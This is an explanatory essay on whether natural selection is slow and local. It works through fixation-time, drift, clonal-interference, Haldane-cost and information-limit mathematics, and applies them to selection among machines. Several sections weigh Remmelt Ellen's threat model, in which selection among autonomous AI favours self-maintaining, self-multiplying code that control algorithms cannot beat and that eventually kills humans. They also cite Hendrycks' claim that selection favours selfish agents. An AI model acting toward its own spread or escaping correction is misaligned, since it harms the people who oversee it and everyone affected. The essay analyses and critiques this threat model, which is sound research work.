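# Is evolution a slow and local optimiser, and would selection among machines be one too?

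## What does it mean to call evolution slow and local?

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, following the geneticist Richard Lewontin and later authors, gives its conditions as variation, inheritance and reproduction. Suppose some wolves have longer legs than others, leg length runs in families, and long-legged wolves catch more prey and so raise more cubs. The next generation will contain a larger share of long-legged wolves, and the cycle repeats. These conditions don't require DNA or even living things, so people can ask whether computer programs and the machines that run them might meet them too.

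The fitness of a variant is the expected number of copies or offspring it leaves, usually relative to other variants. Its selection coefficient, *s*, is its relative advantage in fitness, so a variant with *s* = 0.03 leaves 3% more offspring on average than its rivals. A variant reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Generation time is the time from one round of copying to the next.

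### Selection as an optimiser

An optimiser searches among many possible arrangements and ends up, much more often than chance would, with ones that score well on some measure. Natural selection fits that description. The arrangements are genotypes (an organism's full set of genetic instructions), the measure is fitness, and the scoring happens as organisms live, breed and die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, explains in *An Alien God* that selection is not random even though mutation is. A gene that correlates even slightly with the number of offspring will change a species a great deal over a few million years.

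Evolution optimises without anybody wanting the result. Yudkowsky compares the spread of genes to water running downhill, and gives human taste as an example. Calories were reliably scarce where our ancestors lived, so genes for loving calories spread, and people still love calories where food is plentiful. An engineer would have built taste buds that track which nutrients the body lacks, so that lettuce tasted delicious to anyone short of vitamins. Species also do not all move towards one shared aim. Genes for better hunting spread among foxes, while genes for better escape spread among the rabbits they hunt.

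Selection also lacks foresight. Whether a variant spreads depends on how many offspring its carriers have now, and what it might make possible in a thousand generations doesn't affect that number.

### A landscape with two genes

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed the fitness landscape, which biologists still use. It assigns a fitness to every possible genotype, as a map assigns a height to every place, and similar genotypes lie close together. A hypothetical organism with only two genes, each of which comes in two versions (*a* or *A*, and *b* or *B*), has four possible genotypes. One change turns *ab* into *Ab* or *aB*, but reaching *AB* takes two. The table gives two invented landscapes for this organism.

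| Genotype | Fitness, landscape with a path | Fitness, landscape with a valley |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* (everyone at the start) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Ab* | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| *aB* | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| *AB* | 1.08 | 1.08 |

In *The Wonder of Evolution*, Yudkowsky explains how complex organs arise without a designer when there is a path to them in which every step is an improvement at the time. Gene *A* is useful by itself and spreads until everyone has it. Gene *B* is useless without *A*, but once everyone has *A*, *B* brings an advantage of about 5% and spreads too. Then a modified *A* that depends on *B* may appear, followed by a third gene that depends on both, until the whole organ breaks if any one piece is missing.

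Where there is a valley, each single change reduces fitness by 3%, and selection removes its carriers. The genotype *ab* is then a local optimum because no single change improves it, although a better genotype exists two changes away. This happens because of epistasis, which means that a gene's effect depends on which other genes are present. Suppose the population could cross the valley only if both mutations arose in the same newborn. With an error rate of one in a hundred million per site, that would happen about once in 10<sup>16</sup> births, or once in ten billion generations at a million births per generation.

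Yudkowsky's real-life example is the human retina. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, and the nerves leave from the front and run back through the retina, which produces the blind spot. Some other animals have retinas the right way round. But turning the cells without also rerouting the nerves would leave an animal blind, and it would be unlikely to have descendants in which the rerouting could evolve. It is less clear how common such traps are. Real organisms have thousands of genes, so every genotype has a huge number of neighbours, and populations can cross a valley without a lucky double mutation. Experiments and mathematics are needed to determine whether evolution in fact gets stuck on local peaks, because a two-gene table is too simple to show this.

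### Three meanings of "slow"

People who call evolution slow may mean any of three things, and the differences matter a good deal once the subject is machines.

Evolution is slow in one sense because a useful change takes many generations to spread through the whole population. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, from November 2007, gives an average of 768 generations for a gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000.

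Evolution also gains little information from each generation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If half of each generation dies childless because of its genes, selection halves the candidates once, which provides about one bit. Thousands of things may have gone wrong for those that died childless, but selection depends only on who had offspring. A programmer, by contrast, can learn from a single error message which line caused the failure.

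The last meaning of "slow" is long calendar time, as in the some four billion years that life took to produce human beings. Calendar time is the number of generations multiplied by the generation time, so the same number of generations can take very different amounts of time. At twenty years per human generation, 768 generations take more than 15,000 years. They take eleven days for a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes and, under the same assumptions, would take thirteen minutes for a program that copied itself once a second. The Dish on Science's *WHAT IS (AND WHAT ISN’T) EVOLUTION* gives lactase persistence, the ability of adults to digest milk, as an example of a change in humans that did not need millions of years.

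The figure of four billion years is also a poor measure of how long selection needs to produce intelligence, because selection was not working towards intelligence all along. A commenter on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* made this point, adding that single-celled creatures that live on rock are probably better equipped to survive in this universe than we are. The age of life on Earth is therefore poor evidence about machine selection, meaning natural selection that acts on AI code, weights, designs or hardware, whether or not anyone intends it. Slow spread and low information gain are more serious criticisms of evolution, because a shorter generation time does not remove them.

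### Two meanings of "local"

"Local" can mean that the search takes small steps. Offspring differ only a little from their parents, so new variants appear close to the old ones on the landscape, and most of the landscape stays out of reach. "Local" can also mean that the search has no lookahead, because each variant spreads or disappears according to how well it does now.

Slowness and locality are separate properties. A bacterium that takes up a ring of DNA from a neighbour acquires a whole working gene at once. Biologists call this horizontal transfer, because the material passes between existing individuals and not from parent to offspring. The step is large, but the gene will still spread only if it helps now. A programmer may do the reverse, changing one line at a time and accepting that the program will not run for the next hour, because she knows what the finished changes will do.

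Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is local in both senses, because it takes small steps and does not look past the next one. At each step, it computes how each of the network's parameters affects the error, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. So if gradient descent is a better search method than evolution, as most engineers would say, evolution's locality alone cannot explain why. Gradient descent is probably better because it uses more information. Each step draws on a measured slope for every parameter, while selection uses only a count of offspring.

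### The objection

Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor write in *Stupidity of Evolution*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, that evolution can reach only a very limited area of the space of designs and searches for new ones very slowly. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gives the reasons. A single gene needs hundreds of generations to spread, and adaptations with several parts take longer. Suppose gene *B* gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of gene *A*. While 1% of the population carries *A*, the average advantage of *B* is 0.05%, so *A* has to become common before *B* can spread. Each further part adds roughly another thousand generations. Species also do not copy good designs from one another, so foxes gain nothing from a new snake venom.

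Yudkowsky contrasts this with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. People can build one part in anticipation of another, change several parts together, and decide which ideas are worth trying. He concludes that a planner who made random changes to a strategy and went through 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3% improvement would lose to almost any competitor.

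Some readers disputed even that in the comments. One said the procedure may be worthwhile if each round of testing takes few enough resources. Others cited cases in which genetic algorithms (programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, alter them at random and keep the best) had found solutions that engineers had missed. Yudkowsky replied that such algorithms do well on small, clearly specified problems and very badly on anything larger. That was his view in 2007. How evolutionary search compares with gradient descent on today's computers is a separate question.

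People have since also used the objection as a reason not to worry about selection among AI systems. In *evolution is dumb and slow right*, Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of controlling AI, reports hearing it from friends in technical safety. They argue that anyone running an optimisation on a computer would choose something more sophisticated than evolution, even if only stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent that estimates the slope from a sample of the data at each step), and that an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would surely design something better still. They also point out that natural selection took about four billion years to produce humans. Ellen accepts both points but denies that they settle the matter.

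### A method, or a process that happens anyway

An engineer might ask whether evolution is a good method for building something. That is a separate question from whether selection will act on machines whatever method their builders use. For example, antibiotic resistance spreads through hospitals by natural selection, even though no doctor would choose natural selection as a way to design a microbe.

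Most of the 2007 essay bears on the engineer's question, as does *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. That paper compares the human genome to the code that engineers write for training an AI, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Engineers take evolution's role in this comparison, and the paper calls the result intelligent design. All of this is compatible with expecting selection to act on the finished systems, because some of them will be copied more than others.

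The objection still has some force when applied to machines, because selection might act on them and hardly matter. If engineers, training runs and error correction change machines a thousand times faster than differential copying does, a sceptic can accept that selection exists and leave it out of the forecast. To answer this sceptic, Ellen has to show that selection among machines would be fast and strong as well as unavoidable.

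### Ellen's reply in four premises

Ellen's argument concerns fully autonomous AI, that is, AI that could maintain and reproduce its own hardware without people. It rests on four premises.

1. Selection is a physical process, and nobody can replace it with a better algorithm. A programmer can choose between gradient descent and a genetic algorithm because a computer runs only what someone loads onto it. Outside the computer there is no such choice: code whose effects lead to more of that code existing becomes more common. An AGI could write new code by some superb method, but the new code too would sit in physical hardware and would persist or disappear according to its effects. Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, adds that a control algorithm works only with the signals that its machinery processes, while selection runs through every interaction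 between the parts and their surroundings. A controller could on this view be much cleverer than selection and still fail to beat it everywhere. The premise is sound wherever the conditions for selection hold, but it gives no magnitude. It therefore depends on two later questions: whether AI systems meet those conditions, and how much selection can change machines that learn and that somebody corrects.

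2. "Code" includes hardware configurations. Biologists treat DNA as the code of an organism because it stays stable while the molecules around it react. In a machine nearly everything is stable, since manufacturers fix the configurations at extreme temperatures (silicon melts at about 1400 °C), and so Ellen counts the physical layout of the parts as code, with software as a tiny portion of the whole. It follows that even a single AI in charge of everything would be a population, made up of all the components in its data centres, power plants and mines. The weak point is inheritance. A chip factory today works from design files, and an accidental quirk in one chip does not reappear in the next. Hardware would have to influence the making of its own successors before such quirks could accumulate. This, too, belongs to the question whether AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection,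 along with the argument of the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that selection among competing AI agents would favour selfish ones, which Ellen thinks roughly right.

3. Code spreads horizontally, and in seconds. Human beings need about two decades to produce the next generation. Ellen estimates that new hardware parts could take days, and notes that software can cross the planet almost at once, without waiting for any new machine. Yudkowsky's essay contains much of the case for this premise already: he observes that genes have no investors or imitators to speed them along, and that a programmer can post a useful piece of code on the internet. But copying is only half of selection. A variant also has to make a difference to how many copies survive, and if that difference takes a month to appear, copying in a second does not shorten the month. The mathematics of how long a useful mutation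 takes to spread shows how much faster copying would help, and the limit on how much information selection can add in a generation shows what it would leave unchanged.

4. New variants come from learning and not from random error. Random changes to working code mostly do harm, and computers correct copying errors easily. In what one may call learning machinery, meaning machines that change their own code or weights in response to inputs, new code comes from computation on existing code and fresh data. Ellen concludes that selection among such variants would be no more stupid than the learning that produced them. Animals offer little precedent. As Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out, an animal generation goes through many billions of steps of learning, and what it has learned is lost when it dies. A trained network, by contrast, can pass on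 everything in its weights to each copy. Still, a system learns to do well at its task, which need not be what gets it copied, and a machine intelligent enough to produce good variants may also be intelligent enough to reject dangerous ones. Two later questions test this premise: whether the variation that selection works on is blind, and whether learning speeds selection up or slows it down.

Ellen concludes from these premises that selection would favour any effect that maintains or multiplies the hardware, that the machines' needs would come to dominate, and that the conditions they create would eventually kill human beings. Ellen estimates that this would take at most hundreds of years. Speed alone does not support this conclusion, because fast selection could favour variants that are harmless to people, and correction could be faster still. The argument also needs a reason why selection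 would favour harmful effects and why whatever corrects the machines would fail to stop them.

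## How long does a useful mutation take to spread?

Suppose one newborn in a population of constant size *N* carries a new variant, and carriers leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one that non-carriers leave. The share of carriers, *x*, then grows by about *s* × *x* × (1 − *x*) per generation. Growth is slow at first because there are few carriers, fastest when half the population carries the variant, and slow again when few non-carriers are left to replace. The share therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time, a pattern called logistic growth.

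The time to fixation follows from the odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*. They begin at about 1/*N*, when there is a single carrier, and reach about *N* when only one non-carrier is left. The odds therefore have to grow by a factor of *N*<sup>2</sup>, which takes 2 ln(*N*)/ln(1 + *s*) generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. When *s* is small, ln(1 + *s*) is almost equal to *s*, and this gives the usual formula:

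generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(*N*)/*s*

Park, Simon and Krug (2009) derive the formula in much the same way in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations*. Yudkowsky uses it in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, and his arithmetic is correct. For a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000, the formula gives 768 generations, or 779 without the approximation for small *s*. It gives 875 generations for the same advantage in a population of 500,000, and 2,763 for a 1% advantage in a population of a million.

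Population size has little effect on this time. Ten times as many individuals add only 154 generations to the 768, while doubling *s* halves the time. For large advantages, the version of the formula with ln(1 + *s*) is the right one. It shows that a variant that leaves ten times as many copies as its rivals takes over a population of 100,000 in ten generations. Few mutations in animals give an advantage nearly that large, but people may well copy one program ten times as often as another. The figure of 768 generations depends on the assumed 3% advantage as much as on how selection works.

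### Most useful mutations disappear

The formula applies only to variants that survive their first generations, and most do not. In the Wright-Fisher model, the standard textbook one, a new generation replaces the whole population at once, and the number of offspring each individual has varies at random. A carrier with a 3% advantage has 1.03 offspring on average but a 36% chance of having none. Biologists call random changes in a variant's frequency genetic drift.

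A mutation's line dies out only if the lines of all the offspring that inherit it die out. If π is the chance that a line survives, the random offspring numbers of this model make the probability of dying out e<sup>−(1+*s*)π</sup>, so π = 1 − e<sup>−(1+*s*)π</sup>. For small *s*, π is close to 2*s*. A mutation with a 3% advantage thus has about a 6% chance of spreading, and about 94% of such mutations vanish although they are useful. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations that introduced a single variant into a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of *s*. The results were close to 2*s* for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones, as they had to, since no probability can exceed 1.

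The 2 in this formula depends on how unevenly offspring are distributed. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, prove for a broad class of models that a mutation's chance of survival is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If a few individuals produce most of the next generation and the variance is 10, a 3% advantage gives a survival chance of only 0.6%. Software copying is probably very uneven, because a few releases account for most copies. If so, a slightly better program would usually disappear through bad luck.

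Mutations that survive spread faster than the usual formula predicts. They tend to be the ones that had lucky early generations, so they behave as if they had started with several carriers (about 17 for *s* = 0.03, by Park and colleagues' estimate). At the end, chance also removes the last few non-carriers sooner than steady decline would. In *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves*, Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues (2026) prove that 2 ln(*sN*)/*s* is the better approximation when *s* is small but much larger than 1/*N*. Their proof is for the Moran model, in which individuals die and are replaced one at a time. With Yudkowsky's numbers, their approximation gives about 534 generations, so his 768 is somewhat too high even on his own assumptions.

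### From generations to years

The table converts both results to calendar time for three generation times.

| Generation time | 768 generations (usual formula) | 534 generations (corrected formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 15,400 years | 10,700 years |
| One day | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 20 minutes | 11 days | 7 days |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about half a million, although selection is equally strong in both. The correction to the formula makes a much smaller difference.

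But 768 generations take eleven days only if the bacteria divide every twenty minutes without a break, and no population has enough food for that. If an experimenter moves 1% of a culture into fresh broth each day, the bacteria multiply a hundredfold and then stop. That makes 6.6 generations a day, so 768 generations take 116 days. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, which began in 1988, uses this routine. Its populations were still gaining fitness after tens of thousands of generations, though more slowly than at the start.

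The same caution applies to software, because a generation in the formula is one round in which the variant's advantage changes the number of copies. If users needed a month to notice which version of a program worked better, 768 rounds would take 64 years, however fast the program could be copied. Code can cross the planet in seconds, as Ellen points out, but that speed sets only a lower limit on the time. The actual time depends on how quickly success leads to more copies.

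### Waiting for mutations

A useful mutation has to arise before it can spread. With an error rate of one in a hundred million per site, a particular mutation arises about once every thousand generations in a population of 100,000. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of surviving, the average wait for one that survives is about 16,700 generations, more than twenty times as long as it then takes to spread.

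The wait is shorter when many different mutations would help. If *U* is the chance that a newborn has some beneficial mutation, the average wait for one that survives is 1/(2*NUs*) generations. Park and colleagues cite estimates from experiments with bacteria that range from one in ten million to one in ten thousand for *U*, and from 1% to 5% for typical advantages. For a population of 100,000 and a 3% advantage, the low value of *U* gives a wait of nearly 1,700 generations, which is the main delay, while the high value gives a wait of less than two, which hardly matters.

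As long as mutations are rare, each finishes spreading before the next successful one appears. Fitness then rises at a rate proportional to *N* × *U* × *s*<sup>2</sup>. Doubling the population doubles this rate because twice as many mutations arise. Doubling the advantage quadruples it, because twice as many mutations survive and each raises fitness twice as much.

### Competition between useful mutations

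When beneficial mutations are common, two may arise in different individuals of a population that reproduces without sex. No descendant can inherit both, so at least one of the mutations is eventually lost. Biologists call this clonal interference. In simulations by Park and colleagues, with an average advantage of 2% and *U* at one in a million, it began at a population size of about 100,000.

Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski proposed a theory of this competition in 1998. As Park and colleagues describe it, a mutation reaches fixation only if no better one gets established while it is spreading. Small improvements are overtaken more often because they take longer to spread, so the mutations that succeed tend to be unusually good. The theory agreed well with the simulations when interference was moderate, but its errors grew with population size, partly because it leaves out further mutations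 in a line that is already spreading.

Those further mutations are the main subject of Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*. In a large population, a second useful mutation arises in carriers of the first while they are still a small minority, then a third arises in carriers of both, and so on. At any time the population contains a range of fitnesses, and its future descends from the few individuals at the top. A useful mutation anywhere else is almost always wasted, because the line in which it arose is about to die out. Desai and Fisher calculate that fitness then rises by roughly

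2*s*<sup>2</sup> ln(*Ns*) / [ln(*s*/*U*)]<sup>2</sup>

per generation. Both population size and mutation rate appear only inside logarithms, so large increases in either have small effects.

In a population of ten million bacteria, with *U* at one in a million and a 2% advantage from each beneficial mutation, fitness would improve by 2% about every 2.5 generations if mutations did not interfere with each other. With interference, the formula gives one such improvement about every 200 generations. Making the population a hundred times larger raises the speed by only 38%, and making beneficial mutations ten times as common raises it by about 70%. Desai and Fisher assume that all beneficial mutations are equally good and that their effects add up, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide. But Park and colleagues found that the formula matched their simulations fairly well for moderately large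 populations.

This result counts against the idea that a vast number of machine copies would by itself make selection among them vastly faster, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's picture of complex adaptations, in which each part must spread for about a thousand generations before the next can follow. In the example with ten million bacteria, a single mutation takes about 1,600 generations to reach fixation by the usual formula, yet improvements arrive every 200 generations because many are spreading at once. Suppose gene *B* is useful only together with gene *A*. In a population without sex, a *B* mutation that arises in an *A* carrier stays with *A* in all later copies, so it has its full advantage from the start, however rare *A* still is.

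Recombination, the mixing of genetic material from two parents, also reduces the waste because it can bring useful mutations from separate lines together in one individual. De Vladar and Barton (2011) conclude in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that sexual populations adapt much more quickly for this reason, although mutations still interfere when very many are spreading at once. Programmers do something similar when they merge two separately improved versions of a program.

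### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued that selection also requires extra deaths, which limit how many genes can spread in a given time. For a new variant to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die or fail to reproduce more often than they otherwise would. If individuals have one copy of each gene, a population has about *s*(1 − *x*)*N* of these "selective deaths" per generation.

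Adding up the deaths from selection over the whole spread gives *N* × ln(1/*x*<sub>0</sub>), where *N* is the population size and *x*<sub>0</sub> is the share of carriers at the start. This total doesn't depend on the selection coefficient, because stronger selection causes more deaths per generation but needs proportionately fewer generations. If one individual in ten thousand carries the variant at the start, the total is about nine times the population size. It is about twice that for a typical gene in organisms with two copies of each gene, and Haldane took 20 to 30 times the population size as a cautious estimate for nature. He also guessed that selection could account for at most about 10% of deaths over the long run. If replacing one gene takes 30 times the population size in deaths, that allows one replacement every 300 generations.

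Proteins in different species seemed to have diverged faster than Haldane's limit allowed, which led the geneticist Motoo Kimura to propose that most such changes are neutral, meaning that they spread by chance and have no effect on fitness. However, *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) shows that Haldane's figure of 300 generations rests on weak assumptions. Haldane compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every beneficial variant then spreading, and such an individual probably does not exist. Warren Ewens instead used the fittest individual likely to be alive and got a limit of about 20 generations. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the comparison and calculated how many surplus offspring a population can lose. They got 97 generations, but kept Haldane's guess of 10%.

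Matheson and colleagues tested that guess with data on 517 genotypes of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, grown under eight sets of conditions. In all eight, selective deaths made up much more than 10% of the total, so 10% is not an upper limit. The plants did not grow in natural conditions, so the result cannot give a speed limit for wild populations, and Matheson and colleagues argue that no general limit exists. Darlington, who compared six hypothetical cases, also thought that Haldane had overestimated the cost, but still considered it high enough that complex organisms never finish adapting to a changing environment.

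The limit should be much weaker for software. In Nei and Felsenstein's calculation, the minimum number of generations between replacements is ln(1/*x*<sub>0</sub>)/ln(*k*), where *k* is the number of offspring per parent that selection can act on. Haldane's 10% corresponds to *k* = 1.1. If each program left a thousand copies and selection could act on all of them, the limit would fall from 97 generations to 1.3. Failed copies of a program also waste far fewer resources than failed animals, although testing them takes computing time. The waste would matter more for robots and chip factories, because each failed copy uses up materials and energy. Haldane's cost is closely related to the information that selection adds, which is also limited.

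### Genes that spread sideways

The calculations so far assume that a variant becomes more common only when its carriers have more offspring than others do. Horizontal transfer breaks this assumption. The gene *mcr-1* protects bacteria against colistin, an antibiotic that doctors keep in reserve for infections that resist other drugs. It often sits on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to their neighbours, including those of other species. Researchers in China described the gene in 2015, after finding it in bacteria from pigs, raw meat and hospital patients, and others soon found it on several continents. The use of colistin on farms gave carriers an advantage, but the gene could also move into strains that were already doing well, so it could spread without one successful strain replacing all the others.

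Suppose each carrier also passes the gene on to neighbours at a rate *h* per generation while most neighbours lack it. In the logistic equation, the gene then spreads at the rate *s* + *h* instead of *s*, and the time to fixation is 2 ln(*N*)/(*s* + *h*). With *s* = 0.03, *N* = 100,000 and *h* = 0.1, the time to fixation falls from 768 generations to 177.

The gene can spread even if it harms its carriers. If it reduces their offspring by 3% (*s* = −0.03), it spreads in about 330 generations at the same rate of transfer. Horizontal transfer also weakens clonal interference, because a useful gene can pass from a line that is being outcompeted into one that is spreading.

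Software normally spreads between existing machines, so Ellen is right that formulas for genes that pass only from parent to offspring underestimate how fast code can spread. The equation also shows that code that spreads this way, such as a computer virus, need not benefit the machines that run it.

### When the advantage keeps changing

Ellen also objects to the 768 generations on the grounds that no variant keeps the same advantage from one generation to the next. Its effect depends on the other genes present and on the surroundings. For example, a single copy of the sickle-cell variant of a human blood gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease, so the variant can be an advantage where malaria is common and a disadvantage elsewhere.

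The objection is correct, but a changing advantage often makes evolution slower. Each generation multiplies the odds by its own value of 1 + *s*, so the odds grow more slowly when the advantage varies than when it stays at the same average. If the advantage alternates between +13% and −7%, the average is still 3%, but two generations multiply the odds by 1.13 × 0.93, or 1.051, instead of the 1.061 from a steady 3%. Fixation in a population of 100,000 then takes about 930 generations instead of 779. If the advantage alternates between +33% and −27%, the average is again 3%, but the odds shrink by about 3% every two generations and the variant declines.

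Fluctuating selection can make evolution look very fast over short periods. Matheson and colleagues mention recent experiments that found rapid seasonal adaptation in *Drosophila* fruit flies. Suppose a variant has a 10% advantage during ten summer generations, and its rival has the same advantage during ten winter generations. The share of carriers rises from 50% to 72% by autumn and returns to 50% by spring. Someone who measured only the summer would report very fast evolution, even though the selective deaths in both seasons produce no lasting change. We therefore can't predict the change over thousands of generations by multiplying a rate measured over a few, in flies or in programs.

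Rare events can also help a variant spread even if it is usually harmful. Suppose a variant puts its carriers at a 1% disadvantage for 99 generations, and then a drought comes in which they survive ten times as often as the others. The ordinary generations reduce the ratio of carriers to non-carriers to 37% of its starting value, and the drought multiplies it by ten, leaving it 3.7 times as high as it began. A steady advantage of 1.3% per generation would have the same effect over the hundred generations. The variant has to be reasonably common beforehand, because one that started in a single carrier would probably die out before the drought.

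## How much information can selection add in a generation?

When a useful variant spreads from one individual in ten thousand to the whole population, the chance that a randomly chosen individual carries it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. By this measure, the variant's spread adds log<sub>2</sub>(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Haldane's count of selective deaths contains the same logarithm, and de Vladar and Barton note that his cost of fixing a variant exactly equals the information gained. That relation holds for asexual populations. Most of the dispute over evolution's speed limit is about the effect of recombination.

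If half of each generation dies childless, selection can add at most one bit per generation, because the share of the population carrying a variant can at most double, even if everyone who dies childless lacks it. Spreading a variant from one in ten thousand to everyone adds 13.3 bits and requires 13.3 doublings, which take at least 13.3 generations. If seven in eight die childless, the share can grow up to eightfold per generation, so the limit is three bits.

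Kimura concluded that the rate at which selection adds genetic information is proportional to the "substitutional load", the fitness that a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces the old one. The value he used for this load, 0.199, corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals have gained about 10<sup>8</sup> bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

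Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a limit he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has *N* offspring on average, the species gains at most about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation over the long run. Four offspring per pair allow one bit and sixteen allow three. He counts only information that shows in the organism's traits. For example, a species gains one bit when it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed. The limit covers all the traits of the whole species, so gains in the brain count against the same limit as gains in the immune system. Worden argues that the limit also holds with sexual reproduction, though he grants that his mathematics was not rigorous.

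If selection can add at most one bit per generation, it could have added at most 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, since the human line split from that of other apes. This assumes that the split happened four million years ago and that a generation takes ten years. Worden infers from this that the human brain contains very little new design compared with the brains of other primates.

### Why sex changes the answer

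MacKay (2002), in a draft of his information theory textbook, describes a model he first circulated in 1999 that gives a very different answer. Each individual has a genome of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. In every generation the population doubles, the less fit half dies, and the rest breed. MacKay compares a population in which children differ from their parents only by mutation with one in which each child takes every bit at random from one of two parents.

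Suppose a genome has 1,000 bits, of which 900 are good, and each child has a single parent and an average of one mutation. Nine mutations in ten spoil a good bit, so the children have on average 0.8 fewer good bits than their parents. They also differ from one another by about one bit, and removing the worse half raises the average by roughly one. The net gain is 0.2 good bits per generation. More mutations would make the children differ more, but would also do more damage. With four per child, the average falls by 3.2 and selection recovers only 2. The best rate is about 0.4 mutations per child, which still gains only 0.3 good bits per generation. MacKay would count that as about 0.6 bits of information.

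Now suppose two parents with 900 good bits each have children together. If their bad bits lie at independent places, both parents have the good version at about 810 places, only one has it at 180, and neither has it at 10. A child inherits the 810 and about half of the 180, so the children average 900 good bits, just as their parents do. But they differ from one another by about seven bits, because a child has an even chance of getting the good version at each of the 180 places. Removing the worse half of the children raises the average by about six good bits per generation, nearly twenty times the best that mutation can achieve.

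Mutation produces variety but harms most of the children, while recombination produces variety without lowering average fitness. The number of places where the parents differ is proportional to the genome's length, *G*. A child inherits one parent's version at random in each of those places, so the spread in fitness among children is proportional to √*G*. The gain per generation grows at the same rate, so a genome a hundred times longer gains ten times as much. Starting from random genomes of 1,000 bits, MacKay's formula gives about 80 generations until every bit is good, an average of 12.5 bits per generation. A simulation with 1,000 individuals fitted the formula closely. He estimates that the same improvement would take 1,000 to 2,000 generations without sex.

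The doubling argument fails here because it treats genotypes as fixed things that selection makes more or less common. No genotype can more than double its share when half the population dies. This limits progress in a population without sex, where every child is a copy of its parent apart from new mutations. With recombination, the best child may have a genotype that no parent had. Selection favours individuals with small advantages at many places in the genome, and their children combine these advantages.

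The population also has to be large enough. MacKay points out that choosing which *N* of 2*N* children will breed supplies at most 2*N* bits, where *N* is now the size of the population. If *N* is much smaller than √*G*, some bad bits spread to the whole population by chance, and recombination can't bring back the good versions because nobody carries them any more.

### The bound of 25 megabytes

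Selection also has to remove harmful mutations, which keep arising. Geneticists call the resulting loss of fitness mutation load. In a November 2007 post, *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information a mammal's genome could maintain despite these mutations.

Yudkowsky began with a principle that biologists sum up as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier at once causes one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in ten thousand spreads to about ten thousand carriers before it causes a death, so it also causes one death on average. On this principle, every meaningful DNA base needs the same amount of selection to preserve it, however important it is. Yudkowsky assumed one bit of selection per generation, as typical for mammals, and one copying error per hundred million bases. He concluded that selection could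 maintain at most about a hundred million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

He then checked the result with a simulation in which each pair had four children and the better half of the population survived. The simulation did not confirm it. Wei Dai, a reader who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of information the population could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. With one error per hundred million bases, this would allow up to about 10<sup>16</sup> bases in principle, far more than the three billion in the human genome.

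A summary of the discussion on LessWrong explains the mistake. Even if each mutation leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations. Suppose individuals carry an average of 100 harmful mutations. With random mating, the standard deviation is about √100, or 10, so the worse half averages about 108 and the better half about 92. If the worse half dies, the average falls by about eight. The population can therefore gain about eight new mutations per individual in every generation without the average rising, although only half its members die.

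The number of new mutations per individual is the mutation rate times the number of meaningful bases, while the number that selection can remove grows only as the square root of the number of bases. The two balance when the number of bases is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate allows four times as many bases.

If all three billion bases in the human genome mattered, each newborn would have about 30 new harmful mutations. By MacKay's formula, selection could remove them as fast as they arrived once the average individual carried a little over 2,000, or about one for every 1.3 million bases. A species without sex would be much worse at removing them. A mother whose children had ten new mutations on average would need about 22,000 children for a good chance that at least one had no new mutations.

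These calculations assume that the worst half of each generation always dies, while in nature many deaths are due to chance. They also assume a large population. So they do not show that the whole human genome is meaningful, and Yudkowsky still thought most of it was junk. He withdrew only his own calculation. He kept the older view, which he credited to the biologist George Williams, that species reached some limit on their complexity long ago, and the estimate of roughly one bit per generation, because nobody sees species gain thousands of bits.

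### Is additive fitness too unrealistic?

Worden replied to MacKay in 2022, objecting mainly that fitness is not a sum of independent contributions. How well a protein works depends on how it folds, which depends on its whole sequence. The Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions from which cells get energy, works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness must at least be a product of the enzymes' contributions. A complex organ may fail if a single detail is wrong.

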